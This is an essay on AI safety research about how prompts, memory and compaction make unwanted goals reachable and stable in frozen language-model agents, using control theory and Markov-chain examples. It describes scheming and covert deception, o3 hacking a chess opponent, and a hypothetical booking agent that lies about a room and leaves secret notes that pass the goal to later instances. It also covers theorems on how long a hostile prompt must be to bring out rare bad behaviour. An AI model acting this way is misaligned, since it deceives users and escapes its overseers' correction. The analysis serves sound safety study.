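# Reachability and stability of goal states in deployed language models

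## Frozen weights, changing contexts and the goals an agent acts on

A large language model is a neural network that continues a passage of text by computing how likely each possible next word is. Companies train such models on very large bodies of writing, train them further to follow instructions, and then sell access to them as chat assistants, coding tools and office software. After that, the model itself usually stays the same until a newer one replaces it, but the goals it works towards change with its input. The same model can argue the landlord's side of a lease dispute in the morning and the tenant's in the afternoon, and some inputs may lead it to work towards something that neither its developer nor its user wants. A goal is reachable if some input can bring the model to act on it, and stable if the model continues to act on it after that input is gone. A goal can be reachable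 without being stable, since a model may adopt a strange aim with very little prompting and drop it a minute later.

### What stays fixed and what changes

A language model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the network turns input into output. A model is frozen if its weights do not change during use, but its context can still vary. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the set of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model receives when it produces output. In practice, the context consists of the developer's instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation, the results of tools such as a web search, and any notes the surrounding software has loaded. An earlier conversation affects a frozen model's output only if information from it is in the current context.

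An instance is one running copy of a model with its own context. A company can run thousands of instances from one set of weights, and an instance receives text from another's context only if software passes it along. Two instances with identical contexts may still produce different text, because the software normally draws each token at random from the probabilities the model computes.

An agent, in Anthropic's short definition, is a language model "autonomously using tools in a loop". The loop is simple enough to write down. Let $\theta$ stand for the weights and $c_t$ for the context at step $t$. The model supplies a probability distribution $P_\theta(y \mid c_t)$ over possible outputs. The agent software draws an output $y_t$, carries out any tool call in it, and receives a result $o_t$, perhaps a web page or an error message. The next context is then

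$$c_{t+1} = U(c_t, y_t, o_t),$$

where $U$ is the software's rule for updating the context, most often plain appending. The weights carry no index $t$, since nothing in them moves. But $c_{t+1}$ contains $y_t$, so the model reads at each step what it wrote at the one before, and behaviour can drift or settle over many steps although the network is the same throughout. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, an essay from an AI safety research group, grants that current models are "in some sense stateless" and argues that changes to what they read might be enough to make them broadly misaligned all the same, that is, to give them goals their developers do not want.

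The context an agent appends to has a maximum length, and well before reaching it models get worse at recalling what the context contains, an effect engineers call context rot. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the software replaces a full context with a summary and the agent continues from there. *REMORY* (2026), a paper on memory for agents, describes the resulting pattern as a sawtooth, in which the input grows, drops at compaction and grows again. In Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, the model writes the summary itself. It keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs, discards redundant tool output, and resumes with the summary and the five files it opened most recently.

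Summarizing an agent's context can lose information. According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), current agents compact their context either when it is nearly full or at fixed intervals, regardless of what they are in the middle of doing. In one run on BrowseComp, a test of web research, a fixed-interval summary removed four facts that the agent had already verified, and the model had to guess. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, lists "summarization drift" as a known weakness of memory kept only in the context, and recommends an outside store that keeps the raw records. Both papers are concerned with facts, but a goal that exists only as text in the context could be lost in the same way. A summary may also turn a passing remark into a standing instruction.

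Long-term memory is information that one instance stores during a task and later instances read in other tasks. It may be kept in a text file or a database. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* also counts shared codebases and office chat workspaces, since one agent can leave text there that another finds. It distinguishes long-term memory from the working notes an agent keeps within a single task. *Memori* (2026), which presents a long-term memory store, notes that memory still depends largely on the system around the model, whereas reasoning and tool use have increasingly moved into the weights.

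However, the mechanism can be harmless, as when an agent keeps working notes. Anthropic describes an instance of Claude that plays Pokémon for thousands of steps and keeps a tally of its progress, for example that one creature has gained eight levels towards a target of ten. After a context reset, the model reads the tally and goes back to training the creature. The line in the notes is enough to restore the goal, even if nothing else in the new context records the decision to aim for ten levels.

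### What it means to say that a model has a goal

A goal state is a condition of a model and its context together, in which assuming the pursuit of a particular goal best predicts the behaviour. The goal is ascribed to the combination because the same weights can book a flight in one context and write a soup recipe in another. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether the weights alone aim to book a flight.

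Nothing here depends on whether a model has inner experience. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) takes the same approach to strategic reasoning. Its concerns about testing apply to any system that behaves as if it reasoned strategically. It gives the example of weeds that evolved to look like crops, which farmers leave standing even though the weeds cannot think.

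Attributing a goal to an agent lets us predict how it will act when circumstances change, which a description of its past behaviour alone does not. An agent pursuing an outcome should take another route when the first is blocked, and stop once it has achieved the outcome. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested predictions of this kind on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. They asked it to walk to a goal square on a grid, one move at a time, and compared its moves with the best possible ones. Then they mirrored and rotated the grids and swapped the start with the goal, changes that would have made a habit such as "go down and to the right" fail. The agent's performance showed no statistically significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and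 reached the goal in every run.

When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. The agent probably doesn't have a second goal of collecting keys in any strong sense, because an agent with that goal would have taken the key nearly every time. "Reach the goal square" is still the best single prediction of its behaviour, though it leaves out a weak pull towards keys. Goal ascriptions for language models tend to be similarly useful but slightly inaccurate.

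The same test separates goals from styles and roles. A style fixes how the output sounds in every situation, so a model that has to write like a pirate won't change its approach when it meets an obstacle. A role is harder to distinguish from a goal because a persona (the character a model portrays, by default a helpful assistant) often has aims. The distinction depends on how far those aims predict what the model does. A villain's plan predicts the villain's lines in a story. If the user then asks for help with a spreadsheet and gets ordinary help, the plan didn't predict the model's behavior outside the story. If the model sabotages the formulas, the role has become a goal state. A single output is weak evidence either way, since an agent that deletes one file may have misread its instructions, or the deletion may be a result of random sampling.

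A model's statements about its aims are also weak evidence. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why by comparing models with animals. People are fairly sure what drives a dog, so they can infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, both the drives and the beliefs are uncertain. In plain conversation there is also no clear line between acting and speaking, so when a model contradicts itself, there is no other behavior to show which statement to believe. Agents are somewhat easier to interpret because they also do things like send emails and change files.

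Still, Arghal and colleagues name two limits to behaviour as evidence of an agent's goals. An agent that fails at a task may lack the ability rather than the goal, and a system with an unwanted goal may behave well because good behaviour serves that goal for now. They therefore also trained probes, small classifiers applied to the network's internal activity, and used them to recover a coarse map of the grid and plans for several moves ahead. The agent's actions were broadly consistent with this map and these plans. The result is encouraging, but the researchers had set the agent's goal themselves, and the method is still some way from identifying an unknown goal in a model deployed in an office.

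Some authors doubt the whole practice of ascribing goals to models. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) asks how anyone could distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from that of winning it within a certain margin, and argues that behavioural measures depend on what the chosen definition of goals and agents already assumes. The point is sound, and it means that ascribing a goal is always a choice among stated candidates. The problem is less serious when the candidates predict very different behaviour, as "finish the report" and "copy the client list to an outside server" do. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, object to the presumption that language model agents sustain coherent goals as normal agents do. Experiments on stability have to test whether they do, and the behavioural notion of a goal allows for the possibility that they don't.

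So a test in one context also gives little evidence of how a model will act in another. As CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out, a model may act differently when it has memory, tools or a role to play, or when it has reason to believe someone is testing it.

### Where an agent's goals come from

Training leaves general tendencies in the weights. Most are intended, such as answering the user's question, but training that scores measurable results can also favour the result over the spirit of the instructions. Kovařík and colleagues mention OpenAI's o3 model, which hacked its opponent in chess to avoid losing. The developer's and the user's instructions add further goals, and so does the task, which may include aims that nobody stated. For example, an agent that answers a customer's complaint also takes on, to some degree, what the customer wants. Notes stored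 by earlier instances bring in those instances' aims. The model's own reasoning is another source of goals. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), though otherwise sceptical of claims about scheming, accepts that agents form goals without instruction when they break a problem into steps, for example by deciding to download a software library.

Of these sources, only training changes the weights. The others carry over to the next step as text in the same context, and training also determines whether a developer's instruction takes priority over an old note.

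### Scheming

*Scheming AIs* (2023), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, uses "scheming" narrowly, for AIs that pretend to be more aligned than they are, understand their training, and perform well in it in order to gain power later for themselves or other AIs. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) uses the word more broadly, for "pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda". The tests that OpenAI built with the evaluation group Apollo Research measured covert actions, in which the model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task. This proxy can count behaviour that isn't scheming, since a model can hide a botched task without any longer-term plan. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) addresses this problem with a second label, "scheming-related", for behaviour that resembles scheming or may lead to it but does not meet the definition.

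Scheming here means covertly pursuing an unwanted goal while appearing to comply, as part of a plan that extends beyond the present task. Carlsmith's definition involves performing well in training, so it is too narrow for a frozen model, which is no longer being trained. Counting all covert behavior as scheming would be too broad.

Carlsmith's preconditions carry over to deployment with some changes. The model must have situational awareness, meaning that it understands what it is and what process it is in. It must have a goal that reaches beyond the episode, which is the stretch of time over which training directly pressures the model to optimise. In Carlsmith's example, a model learns to collect gold coins in each training episode and ends up with the goal of collecting them over all time. The model must also judge that good performance now will bring power later. Kovařík and colleagues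 list misalignment, strategic reasoning and situational awareness. After deployment, the task replaces the episode, and the model has to get past oversight instead of training.

A person who plans for next month expects to remember the plan, but if an instance's context ends tonight, its plan will carry over only if a note or a changed file preserves it, or if a later instance arrives at the same idea unaided.

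Most analysis has focused on whether training would produce a schemer. Carlsmith put the chance at about 25% for a goal-directed, situationally aware model somewhat more capable than humans, trained by the standard methods of the time. A model with long-term memory could also become a schemer after training. Redwood Research argues that an AI that is aligned at the end of training, or that schemes only occasionally, could become a consistent schemer through what its instances write down and later instances read.

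### An office agent with an odd aim

Suppose a firm runs an agent that books meeting rooms and answers staff mail. A new instance starts each working day and reads the firm's instructions and a notes file that earlier instances wrote. On Tuesday the instance reads a long and bitter mail thread about noise from the fourth-floor meeting room. That afternoon it starts keeping the room empty, though nobody asked it to. It offers other rooms first, and when someone asks for the fourth-floor room, it falsely replies that the room is out of service. One such reply could be a mistake about the calendar. But after six of them, with a new excuse whenever the facts rule out the last one, the goal "keep the room empty" predicts the instance's behavior better than its instructions do.

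The firm would want to know how easily this could happen again. Perhaps it took that particular thread after four hours of other mail, or perhaps any complaint about noise would be enough. The firm would also want to know whether the goal will persist on Wednesday. The software discards the context overnight, so if the instance wrote nothing down, the next one will book the room as usual unless the thread comes up again. If the instance left the note "fourth-floor room out of service", Wednesday's instance will probably turn people away too, but only because it believes the note, and it will book the room once somebody corrects it. A note telling later instances to keep the room free and not to mention this to staff would pass on both the goal and the secrecy.

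## Reachable and stable goal states defined, with a worked example

Control theory is the branch of mathematics and engineering that deals with steering a system, such as an aircraft or a boiler, through its inputs. The firm wants to know how easily the booking agent's odd aim can arise and whether it will last, and control theory's definitions make both questions exact. These definitions apply fairly well to a frozen language model, although they need some changes to account for text and random sampling.

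### A frozen model as a system with inputs

In control theory, a system has a state, an input, and a rule that gives the next state from the other two. The state of a deployed model is its context, so

$$c_{t+1} = F(\theta, c_t, u_t).$$

The weights $\theta$ and the context $c_t$ are those of the agent loop above, and $u_t$ is whatever arrives from outside during turn $t$, such as a user's message or a tool result. $F$ combines the model's output with the software's update rule $U$. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi et al., 2023) describes language models in this way one token at a time. At each step, the person in control either adds a token to the text or passes, in which case the model adds one.

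The reachable set contains every context that permitted inputs can bring about within $T$ turns from a starting context $c_0$:

$$R_T(c_0) = \{\, c : c_t = c \text{ for some } t \le T \text{ and some permitted inputs } u_0, \dots, u_{t-1} \,\}.$$

A goal state corresponds to a set of contexts, $G$, because the same agent can be working to keep the same room empty in many transcripts. The goal state is reachable if $R_T(c_0)$ contains at least one member of $G$.

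Whether a goal state is reachable depends heavily on which inputs are permitted. Someone who writes the developer's instructions can bring about more than someone who can only email the agent, and a ten-page input can do more than a ten-word one. Bhargava and colleagues therefore define their reachable sets with a maximum prompt length. They also exclude the trivial case in which the input spells out the output. Goals need the same precaution, because anyone with access can paste "I want to keep the fourth-floor room empty" into the context. The goal is reached only if the model then acts on it.

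Controllability is a much stronger property. A system is controllable if permitted inputs can take it from every starting state to every other state. Language models don't need to meet that standard, and *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker version, in which a model is controllable on a chosen set of outcomes if all of them are reachable from every starting prompt. Suppose the booking agent adopts its odd aim after four hours of complaints, but no permitted input can induce that aim in a fresh context. The aim is then reachable from one starting point but not from the other, so the agent is not controllable on any set of goals that includes that aim.

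### Attractors, basins and random outputs

Reachability concerns the most effective input anyone could find, while stability concerns what happens afterwards under ordinary inputs, such as the usual staff mail. With those ordinary inputs held fixed, an attractor is a set of states that the system moves towards from many starting points and does not leave once there. Those starting points are its basin. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom, so the bottom is an attractor and the inside of the bowl is its basin. The bottom is also stable, because a marble there rolls back after a nudge. A marble balanced on top of an upturned bowl is also at rest, but its position is unstable because it rolls off after a nudge and does not return.

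Both "return" and "nudge" are harder to define for text. When software keeps appending to the context, the same context never recurs, so "return" has to mean return to the set $G$. Disturbances also have no natural measure of size, since the word "not" can reverse an instruction while three pages of irrelevant text may change nothing. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) measures disturbances in tokens of inserted text and reports that text written to fit the conversation moved a model's output far more than neutral text of the same length. Anyone claiming that a goal state is stable therefore has to specify the disturbance.

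Random sampling is a deeper problem for the definitions. The standard formula for turning a model's scores into probabilities gives every token a nonzero chance. If the software samples from all tokens, every goal state that text could express has a tiny chance of arising unprompted, and a goal state can also end at any turn. Under strict definitions, almost every goal state would then be reachable and almost none would be an attractor. Bhargava and colleagues avoid this by having the model always choose its most likely token, which makes the system deterministic. Cheng and colleagues keep the randomness but disregard outcomes whose probability falls below a chosen cut-off.

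A natural way to fix the definition of stability is to require long-lived states rather than permanent ones. We can then measure stability as the probability that a model now in $G$ is still in $G$ after $n$ turns, with $n$ chosen to suit the task. A goal state that lasts 200 turns on average is effectively permanent in a 20-turn conversation but brief for an agent that runs for months.

Writing on language models often uses "attractor" more loosely, for any end point that many conversations share. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had two copies of the same model debate controversial topics, mostly for 20 turns, and placed each reply on a numerical map where similar texts lie close together. Each model's final replies clustered in a separate region, which they call an "attractor-like basin", stating that the term is an analogy. The same regions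 appeared when the roles were neutral instead of opposing, and when the runs were repeated with different random seeds. This is good evidence about where such debates end. But the role instructions stayed in force throughout, and a run that stops at turn 20 can't show whether the model would have stayed in that region.

Kaplanski's test is stricter and requires a pattern to pass at least three of four checks. The first is that the state just before the end predicts the final cluster with at least 70% accuracy. The second is that runs revisit the region, or stay in it, more than they would in a comparison without the pattern. The third is that the finding holds under different ways of mapping text to numbers, and the fourth is that runs re-enter the region, draw closer together or collapse into it. All four checks measure patterns in text, so a pattern that passes them may be an attractor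 in style without being an attractor in goals.

### Three kinds of persistence and how to tell them apart

A goal that is still there after 50 turns may have persisted for quite different reasons.

The simplest reason a goal state persists is that the input that induced it is still present. A sales agent whose instructions tell it to promote the premium plan reads that line again at every turn. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) defines goal persistence as maintaining objectives through disturbances in a conversation until they are completed, revised or expired, and argues that current models do this badly because their objectives are "re-instantiated from the latest prompt". If this were the only reason, every goal would depend on an input that is still there. Removing the input tests this. For the booking agent, this means deleting the bitter mail thread from the context, leaving everything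 else in place, and asking for the fourth-floor room.

If the agent still refuses, the goal has outlasted its original cause. Since the weights are frozen, something else in the context must be combining with them to sustain it, most likely the agent's own earlier output. Six false replies about the room being out of service are a strong cue for a seventh. The goal may still be fragile, so the next step is to disturb the state, perhaps with ten turns of unrelated work or a colleague's remark that the noise has stopped. If the goal survives the deletion but disappears at the first interruption, it is not stable.

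Kaplanski's experiments come close to a pure disturbance test. GPT-4o-mini, a small, old OpenAI model, extended its own text for 30 steps, and at one step the software inserted foreign text. With 400 inserted tokens, about 67% of runs ended in a different cluster from the matching undisturbed runs. But two undisturbed runs from the same prompt also ended in different clusters about 35% of the time, through sampling alone. The insertion therefore accounts for only about 32 percentage points. Without this comparison, researchers would have mistaken ordinary randomness for instability.

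The lasting effect also depended on the surrounding software. When the software kept only the last 12,000 characters of the history, about 36% of the runs with 400 inserted tokens jumped out of their original cluster at the insertion and were outside it at the end. When it kept the full history, the figure was about 50%, rising to between 75% and 80% with 1,500 inserted tokens. Since the weights were the same in both cases, stability depends on both the model and its rule for updating the context, and a firm could change it by changing a setting in its memory software.

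A goal state is self-reinforcing if it causes actions that make its own return or spread more likely. The note telling Wednesday's instance to keep the room free does this, and copying the note to other sessions could spread the goal to other agents. One can test for self-reinforcement by resetting the context, leaving the notes and files in place, and starting a new instance. This instance must be compared with another new instance whose predecessor never had the goal, because the goal may be easy to enter from many starting contexts. If any complaint about noise triggers the goal, it will reappear on Wednesday whatever Tuesday's instance did. The trained habit of answering the user's question also returns after every reset, because the weights produce it from nearly any starting context. A goal counts as self-reinforcing only if its return rate is higher than the rate in the comparison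 instance.

The kinds can occur together. On Tuesday evening the booking agent may have the thread in its context, six of its own false replies and a note in the file, and removing one of them could leave the behaviour unchanged. An investigator who deletes the thread and sees no difference has learned only that the thread is no longer necessary. It may still have started the behaviour.

### Two models with different entry and exit rates

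Suppose an instance is either in a particular goal state or outside it. At each turn, an instance outside enters with probability $p$, the entry rate, and an instance inside leaves with probability $q$, the exit rate. Nothing else matters, including how long the instance has been there. Mathematicians call this a two-state Markov chain. If $s_t$ is the probability of being in the state at turn $t$, then

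$$s_{t+1} = (1-q)\,s_t + p\,(1-s_t).$$

In the long run, $s_t$ settles at the value $s$ where departures balance arrivals, $qs = p(1-s)$, so the share of time spent in the state is $p/(p+q)$. The length of a stay depends only on $q$. It is exactly $k$ turns with probability $(1-q)^{k-1}q$, and $1/q$ turns on average. *The 4/δ Bound* (2025) uses the same formula for the number of attempts a language model makes at one stage of its work when paired with a program that verifies its output.

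Now take two models whose rates differ widely.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Entry rate per turn, $p$ | 0.02 | 0.0005 |
| Exit rate per turn, $q$ | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Long-run share of time in the state | 3.8% | 9.1% |
| Average stay | 2 turns | 200 turns |
| Chance that 1,000 one-turn tests see an entry | almost 100% | 39% |
| Chance of remaining through 50 further turns | practically zero | 78% |

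An evaluation team runs 1,000 independent tests on each model. Each test starts outside the state and lasts one turn. The team can expect to see A's goal about 20 times, and the chance of never seeing it is $0.98^{1000}$, or about two in a billion. The chance of never seeing B's goal is $0.9995^{1000}$, or 61%, and the team would need about 6,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A therefore looks like the model with the problem after the first 1,000 tests.

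But once B is in the state, it remains through 50 further turns with probability $0.995^{50}$, which is 0.78. For A the figure is $0.5^{50}$, less than one in a quadrillion. B also spends more than twice as large a share of its time in the state, although this takes a while to show. For an instance that starts outside, the probability of being in the state after $n$ turns is

$$s_n = \frac{p}{p+q}\left(1 - (1-p-q)^n\right).$$

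A is close to its long-run share after five turns. B has reached only 2.2% after 50 turns and overtakes A at about turn 100. A team that tests 30-turn conversations will therefore rank the two models in the opposite order from a firm that runs agents for a week.

The team could have learned more about B from the same 1,000 turns. It could have written a transcript in which the model is already pursuing the goal, rather than waiting for the goal to appear, and run 20 copies from there for 50 turns each. About 16 of B's copies would still be in the state at the end, and none of A's. This relies on the substantial assumption that a model leaves a state someone else wrote for it at the same rate as one it entered by itself. This test also wouldn't measure how often B enters the state.

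### Where the example is too simple

Simple chains describe some real conversations on average. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model opposing views on a decision, let them talk for ten rounds, and treated agreement and disagreement as the two states. A two-state chain predicted the share of conversations in agreement at each turn with an average error of 7.1 percentage points. A chain that also used the turn before last did only slightly better, with an error of 6.3 points, while predicting the same share at every turn gave an error of 12.2. These errors are for pooled conversations. Within single conversations, a measure of agreement that the researchers read from the network's internal activity swung back and forth and did not reliably follow what the models said.

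Pooling can also hide differences between contexts. Suppose B's entry rate of 0.0005 is an average, with a rate of 0.05 in 1% of contexts and zero in the rest. Running one test in each of a thousand randomly chosen contexts still has a 39% chance of finding the goal, but running a thousand tests in a single context can find it only if that context is in the 1%. So repeating one test prompt many times may produce a large sample but almost no information about the entry rate in actual use.

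Even within one conversation, the rates change with the input. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions and then pressed them to reconsider, treating right and wrong answers as the two states. For Claude 3.5 Haiku on mathematics questions, which the researchers also reworded at each turn, the estimated long-run accuracy was 13 percentage points below the first-turn accuracy when the prompt was "Think again", and 35 points below when it was "You are wrong". The model's weights were the same in both cases, so neither figure alone measures the stability of its answers.

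The long-run share is also a forecast, and it can fall outside the range observed. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, asked "Are you sure?" repeatedly, He and colleagues estimated a long-run accuracy of 25.8%, although the lowest accuracy in the ten turns they ran was 36.4%. The estimate is right only if the rates from those turns hold indefinitely.

A two-state chain leaves out the influence of answers before the most recent one. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, measured how often refusals, false answers and flattery carry over from one answer to the next. On one set of harmful requests, three open models refused again after a refusal 90% of the time, which gives an exit rate of 0.10 and an average stay of ten turns. The most recent answer had the largest influence, but refusals two and three turns back also had some. That could mean that each refusal makes the next more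 likely. It could also result from pooling conversations with different exit rates, since those with high rates leave the refusing group early and the persistent ones remain.

A state carries over only if being in it raises the chance of being in it next turn, which requires $1-q$ to be larger than $p$. A high rate of staying doesn't show this by itself. On one set of factual questions, the same models gave a false answer 74% of the time after a false answer and 62% of the time after a correct one, so the high rate of staying mostly reflected how common mistakes were. By this standard, even model A's goal carries over strongly (0.5 against 0.02), though not for long.

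The refusals in *Old Habits Die Hard* also persisted partly because of the order of the questions. *Old Habits Die Hard* placed similar questions next to each other, so a harmful request that drew a refusal was likely to be followed by another that did too. To separate this effect from the influence of earlier answers, the researchers kept the question fixed in one model, Llama 3.1, and varied only the preceding answer. If the preceding answer had no influence, the rates of staying in the two states would add up to 1. They added up to 1.17 and 1.05 on the two sets of harmful requests, compared with 1.57 and 1.59 in the main experiment. The comparison is rough, because the main experiment's figures average three models, while the fixed-question figures cover only questions that Llama had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. It still suggests that much of the persistence came from the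 order of the questions, and a smaller part from the models' own earlier refusals.

The example treats $p$ and $q$ as fixed, but an agent can change both. An agent in a goal state may lower $q$ by avoiding a conversation that would have talked it out of the goal, and may raise $p$ for its successors by writing to memory. If the booking agent's note raises the entry rate of Wednesday's instance from 0.0005 to 0.5 per turn, the goal has a 99.9% chance of returning within ten turns, even though the overnight reset ended Tuesday's stay.

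## Which goals a prompt can induce in a frozen model

In the booking example, one line in a notes file raised an agent's entry rate a thousandfold. A better-chosen text might do more, and researchers have studied the limits of what text can do in two ways. Some search for inputs that produce a chosen output and count how often the search succeeds. Others make assumptions about how a model responds to text and prove what follows. Nearly all of this work concerns outputs, such as a particular word or a hostile sentence, and doesn't show whether the model would go on to pursue a goal. Experiments on agents bear more directly on goals, but their results depend heavily on small details of the set-up.

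### From single words to meanings

Bhargava and colleagues measured how much a very short prompt can do. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from a collection of Wikipedia text and picked a target token for each. Search algorithms then looked for up to ten tokens which, placed before the passage, would make the target the model's most likely next token. Their measure, k-ε controllability, tolerates some failures. A model is k-ε controllable on a set of passages and targets if prompts of at most $k$ tokens fail for at most a share $\epsilon$ of them:

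$$\Pr\{\, y \notin R^k(x_0) \,\} \le \epsilon,$$

where $x_0$ is the passage, $y$ the target and $R^k(x_0)$ the set of outputs reachable with $k$ tokens or fewer.

With ten prompt tokens, the search produced the token that actually came next in over 97% of cases, and any of the model's 75 most likely tokens in at least 85%. For targets drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, it succeeded 46% of the time on Falcon-7b, one of the three models. Among the random targets it reached, the model's initial ranking of the target had almost no effect on the number of prompt tokens needed. A few of the least likely tokens became the most likely with four or fewer prompt tokens. A low initial probability was therefore poor evidence that an output was unreachable.

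A failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists, so these shares are lower limits. Bhargava and colleagues also proved that some outputs are unreachable for a single self-attention layer, the part of the network where tokens exchange information. If the passage's own contribution to the layer's output points too far away from the desired output, $k$ extra tokens can't cancel it. The amount they can cancel grows in proportion to $k$. The theorem doesn't cover a whole network. The percentages come from small 2023 models producing one token each and are now mostly of historical interest.

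A goal doesn't depend on exact words. The booking agent can turn people away in hundreds of phrasings, and the firm would object to all of them. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) defined a meaning as a class of sentences that the trained model treats as equivalent, and considered only text that somebody might plausibly have posted on the internet. They argue that a well-trained model can reach any meaning with some small probability, because random sampling eventually produces every meaning. They call a model "controllable" only if some prompt brings about the chosen meaning almost surely.

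Their case for the stronger property is much weaker. It rests on a postulate that the mapping from input meaning to output meaning is effectively one-to-one and covers every output meaning, so that a user can work back from any output to an input that causes it. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, and their experiments test only whether one network can both predict words and represent meanings. A model trained to refuse also gives much the same refusal to many different requests, which is evidence against a one-to-one mapping. Still, the distinction between reaching a meaning at all and reaching it reliably is useful, and it applies to goals too.

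### How far plain requests get

Cheng and colleagues tested reliability directly on newer models. They asked three small models to write a story with a requested formality between 0 and 1, scored it with a separate classifier, and after each turn told the model its score and whether it had been too formal or too casual. Without examples in the request, none of the models covered the full range within five turns, and all leaned formal. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the range, though they often overshot after feedback, and SmolLM3-3B still didn't cover it. Larger models did better, but without examples a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model still missed the requested value by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for picking values at random.

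The researchers had checked that some input could produce the formality levels they requested, so these failures don't show that the missing levels were unreachable. Asking for a number and then complaining about the result failed, but that is only one narrow family of inputs. Formality is also an easier target than a goal, because it can be scored from a single story.

The lasting contribution is a sample size. Suppose that outcomes fall into $N$ categories and that a tester wants to see, with confidence $1-\delta$, every category whose probability is at least $p_{\min}$. Then

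$$m \ge \max\!\left(N,\ \frac{\ln(\delta/N)}{\ln(1-p_{\min})}\right)$$

sampled conversations are enough, whatever the model looks like inside. With two categories, safe and unsafe, a cut-off of 1% and 95% confidence, $m$ is 368. If 368 conversations contain nothing unsafe, the tester can be fairly sure that unsafe outcomes have a probability below 1%. But this holds only for conversations drawn in the same way as the test conversations, as Cheng and colleagues state plainly, and someone who wants the unsafe outcome will choose inputs differently.

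### The mixture theorem

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked what such a person could achieve in principle. A language model learns from many kinds of writers, polite and rude, honest and dishonest. They therefore treat the model's probability distribution over text as a mixture of two imaginary writers:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+ .$$

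$P_-$ behaves badly in some specific respect, $P_+$ behaves well, and $\alpha$ is the weight of $P_-$ before the model has read anything. Anyone can split a distribution in two like this, so the equation by itself assumes very little. The main assumptions are two further conditions. First, $P_-$ must behave badly on average after every prompt, with an expected score no higher than some negative number $\gamma$ on a scale from −1 to +1. Second, $P_-$ and $P_+$ must remain distinguishable. In text sampled from $P_-$, the natural logarithm of each new sentence's probability must be higher under $P_-$ than under $P_+$, by more than a fixed amount $\beta$ on average.

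Reading a prompt $x$ shifts the weights of the two writers by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating odds on evidence:

$$\frac{w_-(x)}{w_+(x)} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(x)}{P_+(x)} .$$

The left side is the odds that the bad writer is at work after the prompt, and the right side is the starting odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how much better $P_-$ explains the prompt than $P_+$ does. A prompt made of sentences that $P_-$ would write raises the logarithm of the odds by more than $\beta$ per sentence on average. Since prompts drawn from $P_-$ achieve this on average, at least one must exist that achieves it. Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt of

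$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

sentences is enough to bring the model's expected score below $\gamma+\epsilon$.

The theorem implies that, if the assumptions hold, some prompt can bring out any behaviour with $\alpha$ above zero, however rare, provided that the model accepts long enough prompts. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the rarity, so a behaviour a thousand times rarer needs about $6.9/\beta$ more sentences. Some common defences have limited effect on this length. If the developer's instructions start the context with well-behaved text, the required length grows in proportion to the length of that text. If the software draws $n$ replies and keeps the best-behaved one, the prompt needs only $\ln n/\beta$ more sentences.

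Wolf and colleagues estimated that $\beta$ was about five times higher for a chat model than for the same model before safety training. Safety training may therefore make bad behaviour rarer, but also make it stand out more, so that each sentence of a hostile prompt has more effect. They present this as a conjecture, and they tested only two behaviours in one model family, which is too little evidence to settle it.

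### The odds, exchange by exchange

To illustrate the odds form, suppose the odds of some unwanted behaviour start at one to a million and each exchange in a conversation multiplies them by 4. After $n$ exchanges the odds are $4^n/10^6$. Since $4^{10}$ is 1,048,576, ten exchanges bring the odds to roughly even. If the odds start at one to a billion, fifteen exchanges do the same, since $4^{15}$ is about 1.07 billion.

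| Exchanges | Probability, starting at 1 to a million | Probability, starting at 1 to a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 8 | 6% | 0.007% |
| 10 | 51% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 94% | 1.7% |
| 15 | 99.9% | 52% |

If the behaviour is made a thousand times rarer, it takes five more exchanges to bring it out. The shift from rare to nearly certain is also abrupt. A tester who stops after five exchanges sees the behaviour in about one in a thousand conversations and may well report that the model is safe, although seven more exchanges would bring it out nearly every time.

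The number of exchanges needed depends heavily on the factor of 4. With a factor of 1.1, raising the odds from one to a million would take 145 exchanges. The factor also has to include the effect of the model's own replies, because a refusal is the kind of text that $P_+$ produces. If each user message multiplies the odds by 4 and each refusal halves them, the net factor is 2 and the conversation needs twenty exchanges. If each refusal divides the odds by 4, the two effects cancel and the odds stay the same. Wolf and colleagues' theorem for conversations similarly requires the user to supply enough text to outweigh all the opposing text the model has written.

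### How well the assumptions hold

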